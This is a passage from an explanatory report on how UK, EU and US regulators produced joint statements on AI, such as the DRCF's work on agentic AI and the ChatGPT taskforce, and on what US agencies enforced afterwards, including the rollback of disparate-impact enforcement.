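This freedom causes some problems for companies. The authorities that signed the scraping statement, including the ICO, want websites to detect bots and block unlawful scraping. Those that signed the competition statement, including the CMA, worry that powerful firms will restrict the inputs that AI developers need, such as large amounts of data. If a social media company blocked a rival's bot from collecting posts to train an AI model, the rival could cite the competition statement in its complaint, and the company could cite the scraping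 statement in its defence.

Rijo recounts that the CMA and the ICO had addressed the general question in a joint statement of May 2021, which argued that competition and data protection were "complementary agendas". This would reassure the company somewhat, but the company would still need to know whether the rival's scraping was unlawful and whether privacy was the real reason for blocking it. Both answers depend on the facts, and the ICO and the CMA would each have to decide under its own law.

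## How the texts come about in the UK and the EU

No UK law requires the CMA and the ICO to settle a question like that together or to publish a common view of it. EU law, by contrast, requires some regulators to consult each other, sets deadlines for their replies, and in some cases lets a majority overrule an authority that disagrees.

### The DRCF and its members

In 2019 a House of Lords committee recommended a new Digital Authority to coordinate the regulators whose work involved the internet. The government did not create one, and in July 2020 the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the DRCF themselves. The FCA became a full member in April 2021.

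The four regulators describe the DRCF as a "non-statutory forum" in its *2025/26 Workplan* (2025), meaning that no Act of Parliament created it. Gill Whitehead was its first chief executive, and Kate Jones took over in 2023. Its core team had 16 members in April 2025, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). Ofcom supplies much of the back-office support. The four regulators employ most of the people who work on DRCF projects.

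The heads of the regulators take turns as chair. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA chaired in 2024/25, followed by Sarah Cardell of the CMA, whose chosen theme for the year was making the UK an attractive place to innovate.

Each spring the DRCF publishes a workplan. To prepare the one for 2025/26, it asked the public in October 2024 what it should work on and received 47 responses, about half from industry and two-fifths from civil society and academia. Several respondents asked it to look at agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The DRCF agreed to study how such systems might develop and to publish something about them in 2026, but it did not promise a joint statement.

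### From a call for views to a letter to ministers

On 10 October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025) described as the next phase in the DRCF's effort to make regulation clearer to innovators. The Hub's first theme was agentic AI, and the DRCF publicly called for views on it that autumn. UK Finance, the trade body for banking and finance, which represents 300 firms, replied with *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), which combined its members' views.

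The DRCF also held a roundtable with companies. In the DRCF's summary of the series, Skyscanner, a travel search company that took part, mentions the need for clear consent and well-defined rules on what a user has delegated to an agent. By April 2026 the DRCF was reporting that firms wanted regulators to coordinate, with rules that focused on outcomes and varied with how independently an agent acts, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the government's website, went further, calling for a "single source of cross-regulator guidance". Some of the firms that would have to follow a joint text were therefore asking for one.

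The CMA was the first regulator to use the answers, and it did so alone. The law firm TLT told clients that the call for views had "quickly fed into" the CMA's consumer protection work, which produced guidance on AI agents and a policy paper on 9 March 2026, three weeks before the four regulators published anything together.

The foresight paper followed on 31 March. The DRCF's horizon scanning team, which studies new technologies before they are widespread, did desk research, wrote scenarios and held workshops with experts from the four regulators. It then combined the results with the responses to the call for views. Although the paper was not policy, the DRCF did not try to agree a shared definition of agentic AI for all four members. The members did agree that AI agents do not fall outside existing law, a point that reappeared in the October statement.

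The paper said that most agents then in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. It said agentic AI might "one day" bring about mass adoption by consumers. That adoption came quickly. Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, reported that by 9 November Meta's Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada and was due in the UK within weeks.

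Over the summer the DRCF was still collecting opinions through another consultation, its *Call for Input* on consumers and AI, which had a deadline of 2 September. It also planned meetings on the subject for later in the year. The ICO moved first, again on its own. When it announced its work with ten AI developers on 8 October, it turned to agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from ICO official Richard Nevinson that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The joint statement came out on 30 October, and the letter to ministers followed 17 days later.

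The regulators addressed the letter to the Chancellor, the Minister for AI and the two secretaries of state responsible for digital policy and for business. It updated them on the regulators' joint work. The regulators wrote that some firms had been constructive but that engagement had not been "consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted by Loosemore).

The last four words of that sentence suggest that some firms had talked to one regulator and not to another. Suppose the maker of Trolley, the invented shopping agent, had discussed its contract with the CMA but had told the ICO nothing about the bank records that Trolley reads. The CMA might have thought the company cooperative, and the ICO might not have known there was anything to ask about. The regulators would discover the gap only by sharing what each had been told, which is much of what the DRCF is for.

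Writing to ministers may also have protected the regulators. If a technology company had tried to go over one regulator's head, as large American banks did in 2008, ministers would already have heard from all four together.

Meta launched Muse eight days after the letter, and the regulators went back to making separate statements. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the ICO could scrutinise the technology and users' feedback as the product developed. The FCA warned that a company cannot escape financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). Some joint work continued, with the CMA publishing user advice it had written with the ICO and a form for reporting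 problems with Muse or any other agent to the DRCF regulators.

### What pushed the regulators to publish

The approaching launch best explains the timing. The foresight paper was published about a year after the workplan that promised it, while the October statement and the November letter came within three weeks of each other, just before the launch of a product with millions of users. The regulators have more or less confirmed the connection. The DRCF introduced the October statement by saying that its members were preparing for the growing availability of personal AI agents, and the CMA wrote that the four had worked together "in anticipation of the launch of these products".

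The government was pressing for economic growth much earlier. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the CMA with a former head of Amazon's UK business, after asking regulators for ideas to support growth. Three months later the DRCF's workplan listed agentic AI under the heading of unlocking innovation and economic growth, although it had a separate heading for protecting people online.

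The pressure became more specific in February 2026. In the joint letter *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the technology and business departments (DSIT and DBT) asked 19 regulators each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on progress every year. The ICO, the FCA and the CMA were among them, and the ministers also wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026).

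The October statement explains how existing law applies to one such use, so it could have been part of the answer to ministers as well as a warning to companies. But the February letter can't have prompted the work, because the DRCF had chosen the subject ten months earlier. Ministers also asked each regulator for its own plan, which it could have supplied without agreeing anything with the others. The pressure for growth probably did more to shape the tone of the texts. In the foresight paper, the DRCF wrote that its members wanted regulation to be "an enabler of, not a barrier to, innovation", and the ICO's comments on Muse began with the benefits of AI agents and then turned to Meta's legal responsibilities.

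The regulators wrote together because their remits overlap, but the remits had overlapped for years, so this doesn't explain why they did so in October. The remits also determined what the regulators left out. Loosemore pointed out that AI agents will deal with public services too, for example on behalf of people applying for a benefit. The four regulators are responsible for preventing harm to consumers, and people using public services are not their main concern. Loosemore complained that nobody senior in government had published a position on this, and that waiting "hands over the initiative to Big Tech".

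### Texts that came quickly, shrank or never appeared

The quickest example comes from finance. In April 2025 the DRCF promised a roundtable at which the ICO and the FCA would ask leaders of financial firms where they found the rules on AI uncertain. The stated aim was to provide certainty and support growth. After the roundtable, the two regulators published a joint statement in June about supporting AI innovation in financial services. It mostly explained what help firms could get in applying existing rules. Industry wanted such a text, the government was asking regulators to be helpful, and neither signatory had to give up anything to agree to it.

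Other joint texts proved more difficult. The CMA and the ICO had planned a joint statement on how competition, consumer and data protection law fit together when companies develop and use foundation models. In March 2025 they published an article instead, and the DRCF reported that their cooperation had "culminated" in it. In the article, the regulators discussed the three kinds of law mainly in relation to whether developers may release their models openly, for anyone to download and modify, or should keep them under their own control. They concluded that their rules support both approaches.

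The article counts as a joint statement, but developers would have learned little from it about how much data they must share with rivals and how much they must keep private. The broader statement does not seem to have appeared under any other title.

The CMA and the ICO also planned to update their 2021 joint statement on competition and data protection during 2024/25, but they dropped the update. The DRCF disclosed this in a footnote to the next year's workplan, explaining that the timing of changes to data protection law had shifted. The reason is sensible, because Parliament was still debating a data bill and a joint position could have gone out of date within months. The episode also shows that changes to either regulator's legislation can delay a text that both want. No deadline obliged the two regulators to return to the subject, although they said they would keep reviewing where firms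 needed more clarity.

The two texts that shrank or disappeared were about competition and data protection, where the regulators' aims conflict most, as they can over scraping. The texts that did come out committed their signatories to less. In May 2024, for example, the ICO and Ofcom published a joint statement on how they would work together to regulate online services. A few cases from one country can't establish a rule, but they fit the theory that regulators sign most readily when signing commits them to little. They also show why it is misleading to study only published statements, since regulators may disagree most on subjects where they never wrote one.

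### Where EU law requires coordination

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created the European Data Protection Board. A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority in the country where it is mainly based. Before that authority decides a case that affects people elsewhere, it has to send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't settle an objection, the Board votes and its decision binds them all.

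This happened to Ireland's authority, which supervises Meta. It had found that Meta was sending Europeans' data to the US unlawfully but had not proposed a fine. Other authorities objected, the Board took their side, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion. DRCF members have no comparable power over one another.

The GDPR also requires the Board to issue an opinion when any national authority asks for one on a question of general importance. The Board has eight weeks to answer and can extend this by six. In September 2024 Ireland asked how data protection law applies to AI models trained on personal data, and the Board adopted its opinion in December. The opinion covered when a model can count as anonymous, when a developer may rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead of people's consent, and what happens to a model if the developer had no right to use the data it was trained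 on.

The Board was much quicker than the CMA and the ICO were with foundation models, though its subject was no easier. But it left most of the answers to national authorities to assess case by case. A legal deadline seems to help regulators produce a text more than it helps them make it specific.

EU law also requires some cooperation between different kinds of regulators. Germany's competition authority had ruled against Meta partly because of how it combined users' personal data. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine whether a company complies with the GDPR, but must consult the responsible data protection authorities and may not depart from their existing decisions. Two years later the Board and the European Commission published draft joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest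 online platforms. The CMA and the ICO face much the same legal problem but can postpone dealing with it.

### The AI Office and the AI Board

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, splits enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's powers to fine those developers took effect in August 2026. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

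The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, is meant to keep all this consistent. It advises the Commission and the national authorities, and can issue opinions and recommendations. In August 2025, for example, the Board and the Commission each concluded that a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The Board can't open cases or impose fines. The AI Office provides its secretariat and attends its meetings without a vote.

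One of the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act gives the AI Office more of the supervision when the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions for some sensitive uses. Before, such a company might have answered to the AI Office for the model and to national authorities for the product. Giving one body the whole job reduces the need for joint statements, but it is difficult outside a structure like the EU's because in most countries the legislature would have to take powers away from an existing regulator.

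The amendment leaves the overlap with other laws in place. A personal AI agent in the EU must still comply with the GDPR, which national data protection authorities enforce, and with consumer and financial rules, which have their own enforcers.

### The ChatGPT taskforce

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. Other European authorities were receiving complaints, and Spain's authority opened an investigation two weeks later. OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time, so the system in which one authority leads and the others comment did not apply, and each authority could act against the company on its own.

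The Board set up a taskforce on 13 April 2023 so that the authorities could exchange information, identify questions that needed a common answer and coordinate what they told the public. The taskforce could not decide cases, so in this respect it was closer to the DRCF than to the Board's own binding procedure, even though it had a statutory basis.

The taskforce published its report in May 2024, 13 months after it started. Its views were preliminary because the national investigations were still going on. It split ChatGPT's use of personal data into stages, from collecting the training data to reusing what people type, so that authorities could ask about the legal basis for each. It also took a position on two defences that OpenAI might use. It said that a company can't pass its legal responsibility to users by stating in its terms that they are responsible for what they enter. It considered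 a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes useful, but not enough to meet the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. An annex gave authorities a common questionnaire to send to OpenAI.

The Italian Garante, acting alone, had already changed ChatGPT with a binding order before the taskforce produced anything. OpenAI added information for users, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and a question about age. The Garante let ChatGPT return on 28 April 2023, after four weeks.

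OpenAI partly settled the questions about who should act next in February 2024, when it established itself in Ireland for data protection purposes. That made Ireland's authority the lead on ChatGPT from then on. The other authorities kept their cases about earlier conduct, including one that Poland's had opened in September 2023 after a privacy researcher complained.

Italy's investigation of ChatGPT was the first in the EU to end in a fine. In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not clearly told people about it, among other breaches. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. The Court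 of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

It is hard to credit the taskforce with much of this. Italy started its case before the taskforce existed and fined OpenAI under its own powers. The common questionnaire probably saved some authorities work and may have improved their questions, but the national files that could confirm this are mostly confidential. The Board evidently found the arrangement useful, since in February 2025 it extended the taskforce's scope from ChatGPT to enforcing data protection law on AI in general.

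### Should UK regulators have a legal duty to cooperate?

The Lords committee that had wanted a Digital Authority in 2019 tried again in December 2021, this time proposing to build on the DRCF. It wanted the forum to have the legal basis and the power to settle conflicts that the government later refused. It also wanted the regulators to have statutory duties to consult and cooperate with each other, and a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament to oversee digital regulation. The committee worried that a voluntary forum depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the four regulators.

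The government answered that a statutory DRCF could blur its members' independence and accountability. This objection is strongest against giving the DRCF the power to direct its members. If the CMA, the FCA and Ofcom could outvote the ICO on what data protection law requires, three regulators with no responsibility for that law would be deciding what it means. The European Data Protection Board overrules national authorities and the EU's system survives, but the Board's members all enforce the same law.

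A duty to consult, or to reply by a deadline, would not have this problem, and Parliament has already created some such duties. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consult the ICO on its codes of practice, and the DRCF reported that Ofcom had done so throughout their development. The law that gives the CMA its newer powers over the largest technology companies requires it to consult the other DRCF members on matters that affect them. These duties apply to particular decisions, and nothing similar covers AI in general. However, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced a bill in the House of Lords that would create an AI Authority to keep regulators' approaches consistent.

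A deadline might have obliged the CMA and the ICO to publish their views on foundation models or explain why they couldn't agree. It would have added little to the work on personal AI agents, where the four regulators produced two joint texts in under three weeks because a launch was coming and they all wanted to speak. The case for a statutory duty therefore depends on how often regulators avoid a subject that firms need them to settle. Nobody has counted these cases, and the DRCF's records make them difficult to count.

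### Who wrote the record

Regulators wrote most of the documents that describe how these texts came about, and they have reasons to present joint work as planned, harmonious and useful. In its 2024/25 report, the DRCF said it had made significant strides, "exceeding expectations in our Workplan". It estimated, without showing the calculation, that joint research on AI had likely saved each member £200,000. The report lists attendance at one generative AI forum as 200 in its highlights and as "over 140" in the text. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the report's other figures.

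The published record also leaves out a lot. The DRCF warned that its report did not capture all contact between its members. The annual report omits the CMA and the ICO's decision to drop the update to their 2021 statement, which is explained in a footnote to the workplan. Contact with companies is even less visible, since the CMA did not disclose its talks with Meta until Muse launched.

Outsiders provide some checks, though most of them also have interests. UK Finance represents firms that want clear rules and low costs, and law firms that write about new guidance are also advertising their services. Loosemore had no evident stake in the October statement, but could comment only on what the regulators had chosen to publish.

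The dates are the most reliable part of this history because they do not depend on anyone's account of motives. The ICO turned to AI agents before the joint statement, the letter followed reports of the Muse launch, and Italy acted before the taskforce existed. What happened between the regulators in those weeks mostly has to be inferred. A researcher could request drafts of the November letter under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers all four UK regulators, although the regulators can withhold some internal advice. The drafts might show, for example, whether an earlier version named the companies that had not been open.

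## What the signatories enforced afterwards

Enforcement records are a better test of a joint statement than its signatories' own accounts. The US agencies' statements of 2023 and 2024 are a good first case, because the agencies pledged to use their powers vigorously and enough time has passed to see whether they did. The competition statement of July 2024 is a second.

### American AI cases before and after April 2023

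The agencies were already taking action over automated systems when they signed the first statement. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, after a referral from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), over the software that chose which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to change the software and paid $115,054, the highest penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed. The table lists this case with the signatories' other main AI cases and guidance up to January 2025, when the administration changed.

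| Date | Action | Who acted | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Order making the photo app Everalbum delete its facial recognition algorithms | FTC | Deception |
| March 2022 | Case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's health data | FTC and Justice Department | Children's privacy |
| May 2022 | Circular on complex credit models | CFPB | Lenders' duty to explain refusals |
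| May 2022 | Suit against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled in August 2023 | EEOC | Intentional discrimination |
| June 2022 | Case against Meta over housing advertisements | Justice Department, after HUD's referral | Discrimination |
| January 2023 | Brief in a private suit against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants | Justice Department and HUD | Disparate impact |
| April 2023 | Four agencies publish the first joint statement | | |
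| May 2023 | Guidance on hiring software | EEOC | Disparate impact |
| May 2023 | Case against Amazon over children's Alexa recordings | FTC and Justice Department | Children's privacy |
| September 2023 | Second circular on credit refusals | CFPB | Lenders' duty to explain refusals |
| December 2023 | Settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition | FTC | Failure to prevent harm |
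| January 2024 | Case against the cash-advance app FloatMe | FTC | Deception and discrimination |
| April 2024 | Brief in a private suit against Workday, which sells hiring software | EEOC | Discrimination |
| September 2024 | Five cases over deceptive uses of AI or claims about it | FTC | Mainly deception |
| December 2024 | Case against IntelliVision over its claim that its facial recognition was free of bias | FTC | Deception |

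Several of the actions after April 2023 had begun well before then. The EEOC announced its $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup in September 2023 (EEOC, 2023), but it had filed the suit 16 months earlier (EEOC, 2022). The suit concerned people who applied for work in the spring of 2020. Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). The FTC's file number for that case begins with 20, which by the agency's convention means that staff opened it in fiscal year 2020. The EEOC's guidance on hiring software came out of an initiative it had launched in October 2021.

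Similarly, the CFPB had already described its work on the home valuation rule, one of the new items in the 2024 statement, as under way on the day it signed the 2023 statement. WilmerHale told clients in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems* (2023) that the 2023 statement "does not break any new ground", and interpreted it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon.

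One promise from that day was specific enough to check. The CFPB said in its own announcement that it would publish a paper on chatbots in banking that spring, and it did so in June. The promise may have had a date because no other agency had to agree to it.

The agencies seldom acted together afterwards, and when they did, it was mostly in ways they had before. The FTC and the Justice Department brought the Amazon case five weeks after the statement, but the FTC has to offer the Justice Department most cases in which it wants civil penalties, and the two had handled the WW case the same way a year earlier. The new joint activity was mainly meetings. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Justice Department brought together the heads of agencies' civil rights offices at least three times.

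### Discrimination cases and deception cases

The 2023 statement was about discrimination, but the FTC's AI cases over the next 21 months were mostly about deception. Its targets in September 2024 included DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Even in the IntelliVision case, which concerned racial and gender bias, the FTC accused the company of deception, for making claims about bias that it could not support. Deception of this kind is much easier to prove than discrimination.

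None of the four original signatories appears to have brought a case in that time whose main claim was that a machine-learning system had a disparate impact. The EEOC addressed the subject most directly, in its guidance and briefs. It had taken no major enforcement action over bias in AI hiring tools by early 2025, according to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*.

Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) described the iTutorGroup case as the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. But the employment law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the EEOC's complaint did not mention AI. The company's software asked applicants for their dates of birth and rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, which did not require AI. Because someone had chosen the age limits, the EEOC did not need to argue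 disparate impact.

Rite Aid is a better example of AI causing harm. Its facial recognition system wrongly matched thousands of customers with people on a list of suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, but its legal charge was that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy, avoiding poor-quality photographs and keeping track of false matches. The FTC banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built on them.

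These two cases did little for the companies' customers and applicants at the time. iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring tutors in the US, so the new hiring policy it promised would matter only if it resumed hiring there. It paid the rejected applicants about $1,800 each. Rite Aid was bankrupt when it settled, had not used the technology for three years, and closed its last stores in 2025. Other retailers may have learned from the order, but nobody has measured whether they did.

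The SafeRent case probably did more to change a product. Two Black women who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers sued the company after landlords rejected them because of its scores. The Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al* summarises their claim as one of disparate impact. In January 2023, the department and HUD filed a brief explaining how the Fair Housing Act applied to such software. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders. The agencies helped, but private plaintiffs brought the case and pursued it to settlement, and the brief came before the joint statement.

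### The reversal

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI the same day. The following week he dismissed two of the EEOC's Democratic commissioners before their terms ended, along with the agency's general counsel (Foley & Lardner, 2025). One of the commissioners, Charlotte Burrows, had signed the 2023 statement as chair. On 27 January the EEOC took its AI guidance off its website, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). The Labor Department also removed its AI guidance, including a document for federal contractors on hiring software.

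In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that this protection was unconstitutional. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president may now dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies at will.

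An executive order of April 2025 required every agency to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. This was the policy change that mattered most for AI, because most biased software contains no explicit rule about race, sex or age, and disparate-impact law is the part of discrimination law that applies to it most easily. The agencies that had signed the joint statements then carried out the order one after another.

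On 15 September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices that by the end of the month they must close every investigation that rested only on disparate impact. It gave complainants letters allowing them to sue on their own. It has also cut many of the statisticians and labour economists who would analyse such cases, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A later administration could quickly reverse the instruction, but rebuilding the staff would take much longer.

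In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule that removed disparate impact from its regulations on organisations that receive federal money, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The firm noted in August 2026 that HUD had proposed similar changes to its own rules, including those on housing discrimination, but had not finalised them.

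The CFPB began by withdrawing 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including the 2022 circular on complex credit models that it had cited in both joint statements. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, stressed that the agency had given no reasons for thinking any particular document was wrong, and called the withdrawal a stay pending review (NCLC, 2025).

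A new CFPB lending rule then took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers words and images but no longer the choice of which neighbourhoods to target with advertising (Bradley, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026). When it signed the 2023 statement, the CFPB had called "digital redlining", the online version of avoiding certain neighbourhoods, a priority.

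The FTC followed on 7 August 2026, when its two remaining commissioners voted to stop bringing disparate-impact claims under any law and to stop treating discrimination as an "unfair" practice under the FTC Act. They also relaxed some compliance terms in settlements with two car dealers, Napleton and Passport, and with a person formerly associated with a third, Coulter. None of these cases involved AI. The FTC had accused the dealers of charging Black or Latino customers more, and had settled with Napleton and Passport before April 2023.

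However, when Chopra and colleagues described the FTC's power to protect consumers from unfair practices, they linked to the commissioners' explanation of why discrimination counted as unfair in the Passport case. The FTC has therefore rejected the legal theory behind part of its own contribution to the joint statement.

This reversal was quicker and more complete than the deterrence model predicted. A single president could change the priorities of all nine agencies, so the risks of a sanction were less independent than the nine names on the statement may have suggested. The Supreme Court's ruling makes it easier for a president to do this again, whether to strengthen or weaken enforcement.

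### Where the joint statements stand now

None of the agencies appears to have formally withdrawn either statement, but most of the work cited in the two statements is no longer in place.

| What the agencies cited | What became of it |
|---|---|
| CFPB's 2022 circular on complex credit models | Withdrawn in May 2025, pending review |
| EEOC's 2022 guidance on AI and disability law | Off its website since January 2025 |
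| EEOC's 2023 guidance on disparate impact in hiring software | Off its website since January 2025 |
| FTC's view that discrimination can be an unfair practice | Rejected in August 2026 |
| FTC's order against Rite Aid | Not among the settlements the FTC relaxed |
| Justice Department's brief in the SafeRent case | Its announcement is now marked as archived |

The EEOC removed its copies of the joint statements along with the rest of its AI pages, and National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that they were still missing on 21 March 2026. The Justice Department has archived its 2024 announcement with a warning that it may be out of date. The FTC's website still has the 2023 text, although the agency deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, many of them critical of technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina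 Khan's Thoughts on AI*.

A company could easily misjudge regulators' current priorities from the documents still on their websites. In March 2026 the EEOC's website still had a plan, running to 2028, that names AI in hiring as an enforcement priority. Only a vote of the commissioners can change the plan, but the chair, Andrea Lucas, had by then announced different priorities that did not include AI.

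### The argument over disparate impact

Suppose Trolley, the invented shopping agent, launches in the US and offers store credit through a lender. The lender's model has learned that people with cheap phones repay less often, so it refuses more of them and, as a result, refuses Black applicants twice as often as white ones. Under a disparate-impact rule, a regulator could ask the lender to justify using phone prices and to consider a fairer alternative. If the law covers only intentional discrimination, the regulator has to show that the lender chose phone prices as a stand-in for race. Bradley notes that the CFPB would still treat such a deliberate stand-in as intentional discrimination.

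The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* sets out the FTC's reasons for giving up such cases. Its main argument is that Congress never gave the agency the power to bring them. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, but Congress didn't list any protected groups in it, limit it to an area such as housing or jobs, or say how a company could justify a practice that affects groups differently. Congress usually settles these points when it bans discrimination. In 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected a similar claim by the CFPB for much the same reasons.

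The FTC also accused its former leaders of avoiding the courts. In August 2024 they included an unfair-discrimination charge in the Coulter case, which the company had agreed to settle. The next day they left that charge out of an almost identical complaint against another dealer, Asbury, which was going to fight the case. This suggests that the commissioners who backed the charge doubted it would survive a trial, though it doesn't prove that the legal theory behind it was wrong.

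The FTC's argument about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is less one-sided. Congress did ban discrimination in lending, and the FTC acknowledges that some district courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act. It responds that no appeal court has done so, and that Congress did not mention the effects of a lender's decisions in the Act. The FTC also argues on constitutional grounds that businesses afraid of statistical disparities will start making decisions based on race to avoid them, which it considers discrimination in itself.

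Critics answer that AI makes disparate impact more important. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an article by the media advocacy group Free Press, argues that most algorithms pick up bias from their data rather than being built to discriminate. One example is a health-care algorithm that gave less money to Black patients because it relied on a record of how much care people had received in the past. An investigator looking for intent to discriminate in that case would find none. Free Press also objected to a July 2026 FTC proposal to treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as deception, fearing that companies could be punished for correcting bias.

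Each side has a stronger case on some laws than on others. The idea that discrimination is unfair under the FTC Act was recent and untested. The FTC first adopted it in October 2022, by a party-line vote. It is much harder to argue that the EEOC lacks the power to act against discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, in 1991. According to FindLaw, the Justice Department nevertheless said in a June 2026 opinion that the long-standing federal guidelines on such claims "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". That opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

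A former Amazon driver is suing the EEOC for closing a complaint under its September 2025 instruction, arguing that the law requires the agency to investigate. The driver had complained that delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks, and that this affected women more than men. Seyfarth thought one plaintiff was unlikely to change the agency's priorities.

### What companies still have to obey

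A law still applies when an agency stops enforcing it. Employers are still liable for the disparate impact of their hiring software, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reminded them in early 2025, and lenders still have to give applicants a reason for refusing credit. But companies no longer have the agencies' explanation of how these laws apply to AI, and most of the risk that a federal agency would pursue them is gone.

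Some of that risk has moved to the states. Since October 2025, California has applied a disparate-impact standard to automated employment decisions, and it can hold software suppliers liable as well as employers. Illinois introduced a similar standard for employers in January 2026. Texas, by contrast, requires proof of intent, so a hiring tool that is unlawful in Illinois could be lawful there.

State and local rules also need someone to enforce them. New York City has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, but received only two complaints about them in two years. When state auditors examined 32 employers' websites, they found at least 17 possible breaches that the city had missed.

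The largest remaining test is a private lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, was consistently screened out, and sued Workday instead of the employers. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting him. The court let the case proceed that July, and in May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people.

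If Mobley wins, suppliers of hiring software would face more legal risk than any of the signatories created for them. But Seyfarth doubts that private lawyers will fill the enforcement gap, because large hiring cases are expensive and rejected applicants are hard to identify.

### The competition authorities after July 2024

Vestager and colleagues had promised, among other things, to be vigilant about partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Three of their four authorities had already begun examining such deals. The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about their partnerships in January 2024. Weeks before the joint statement, the European Commission decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI and that EU merger rules did not apply to their partnership.

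The CMA then decided four cases and blocked none of the deals. In September 2024 it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, as a merger and cleared it. Later that month it found that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK business was too small. In November it found that it could not review Alphabet's investment in Anthropic either, because Alphabet had not gained enough influence over the company. In March 2025, after 15 months, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was also outside its merger powers. A CMA official said the decision did not give the partnership a clean bill of health.

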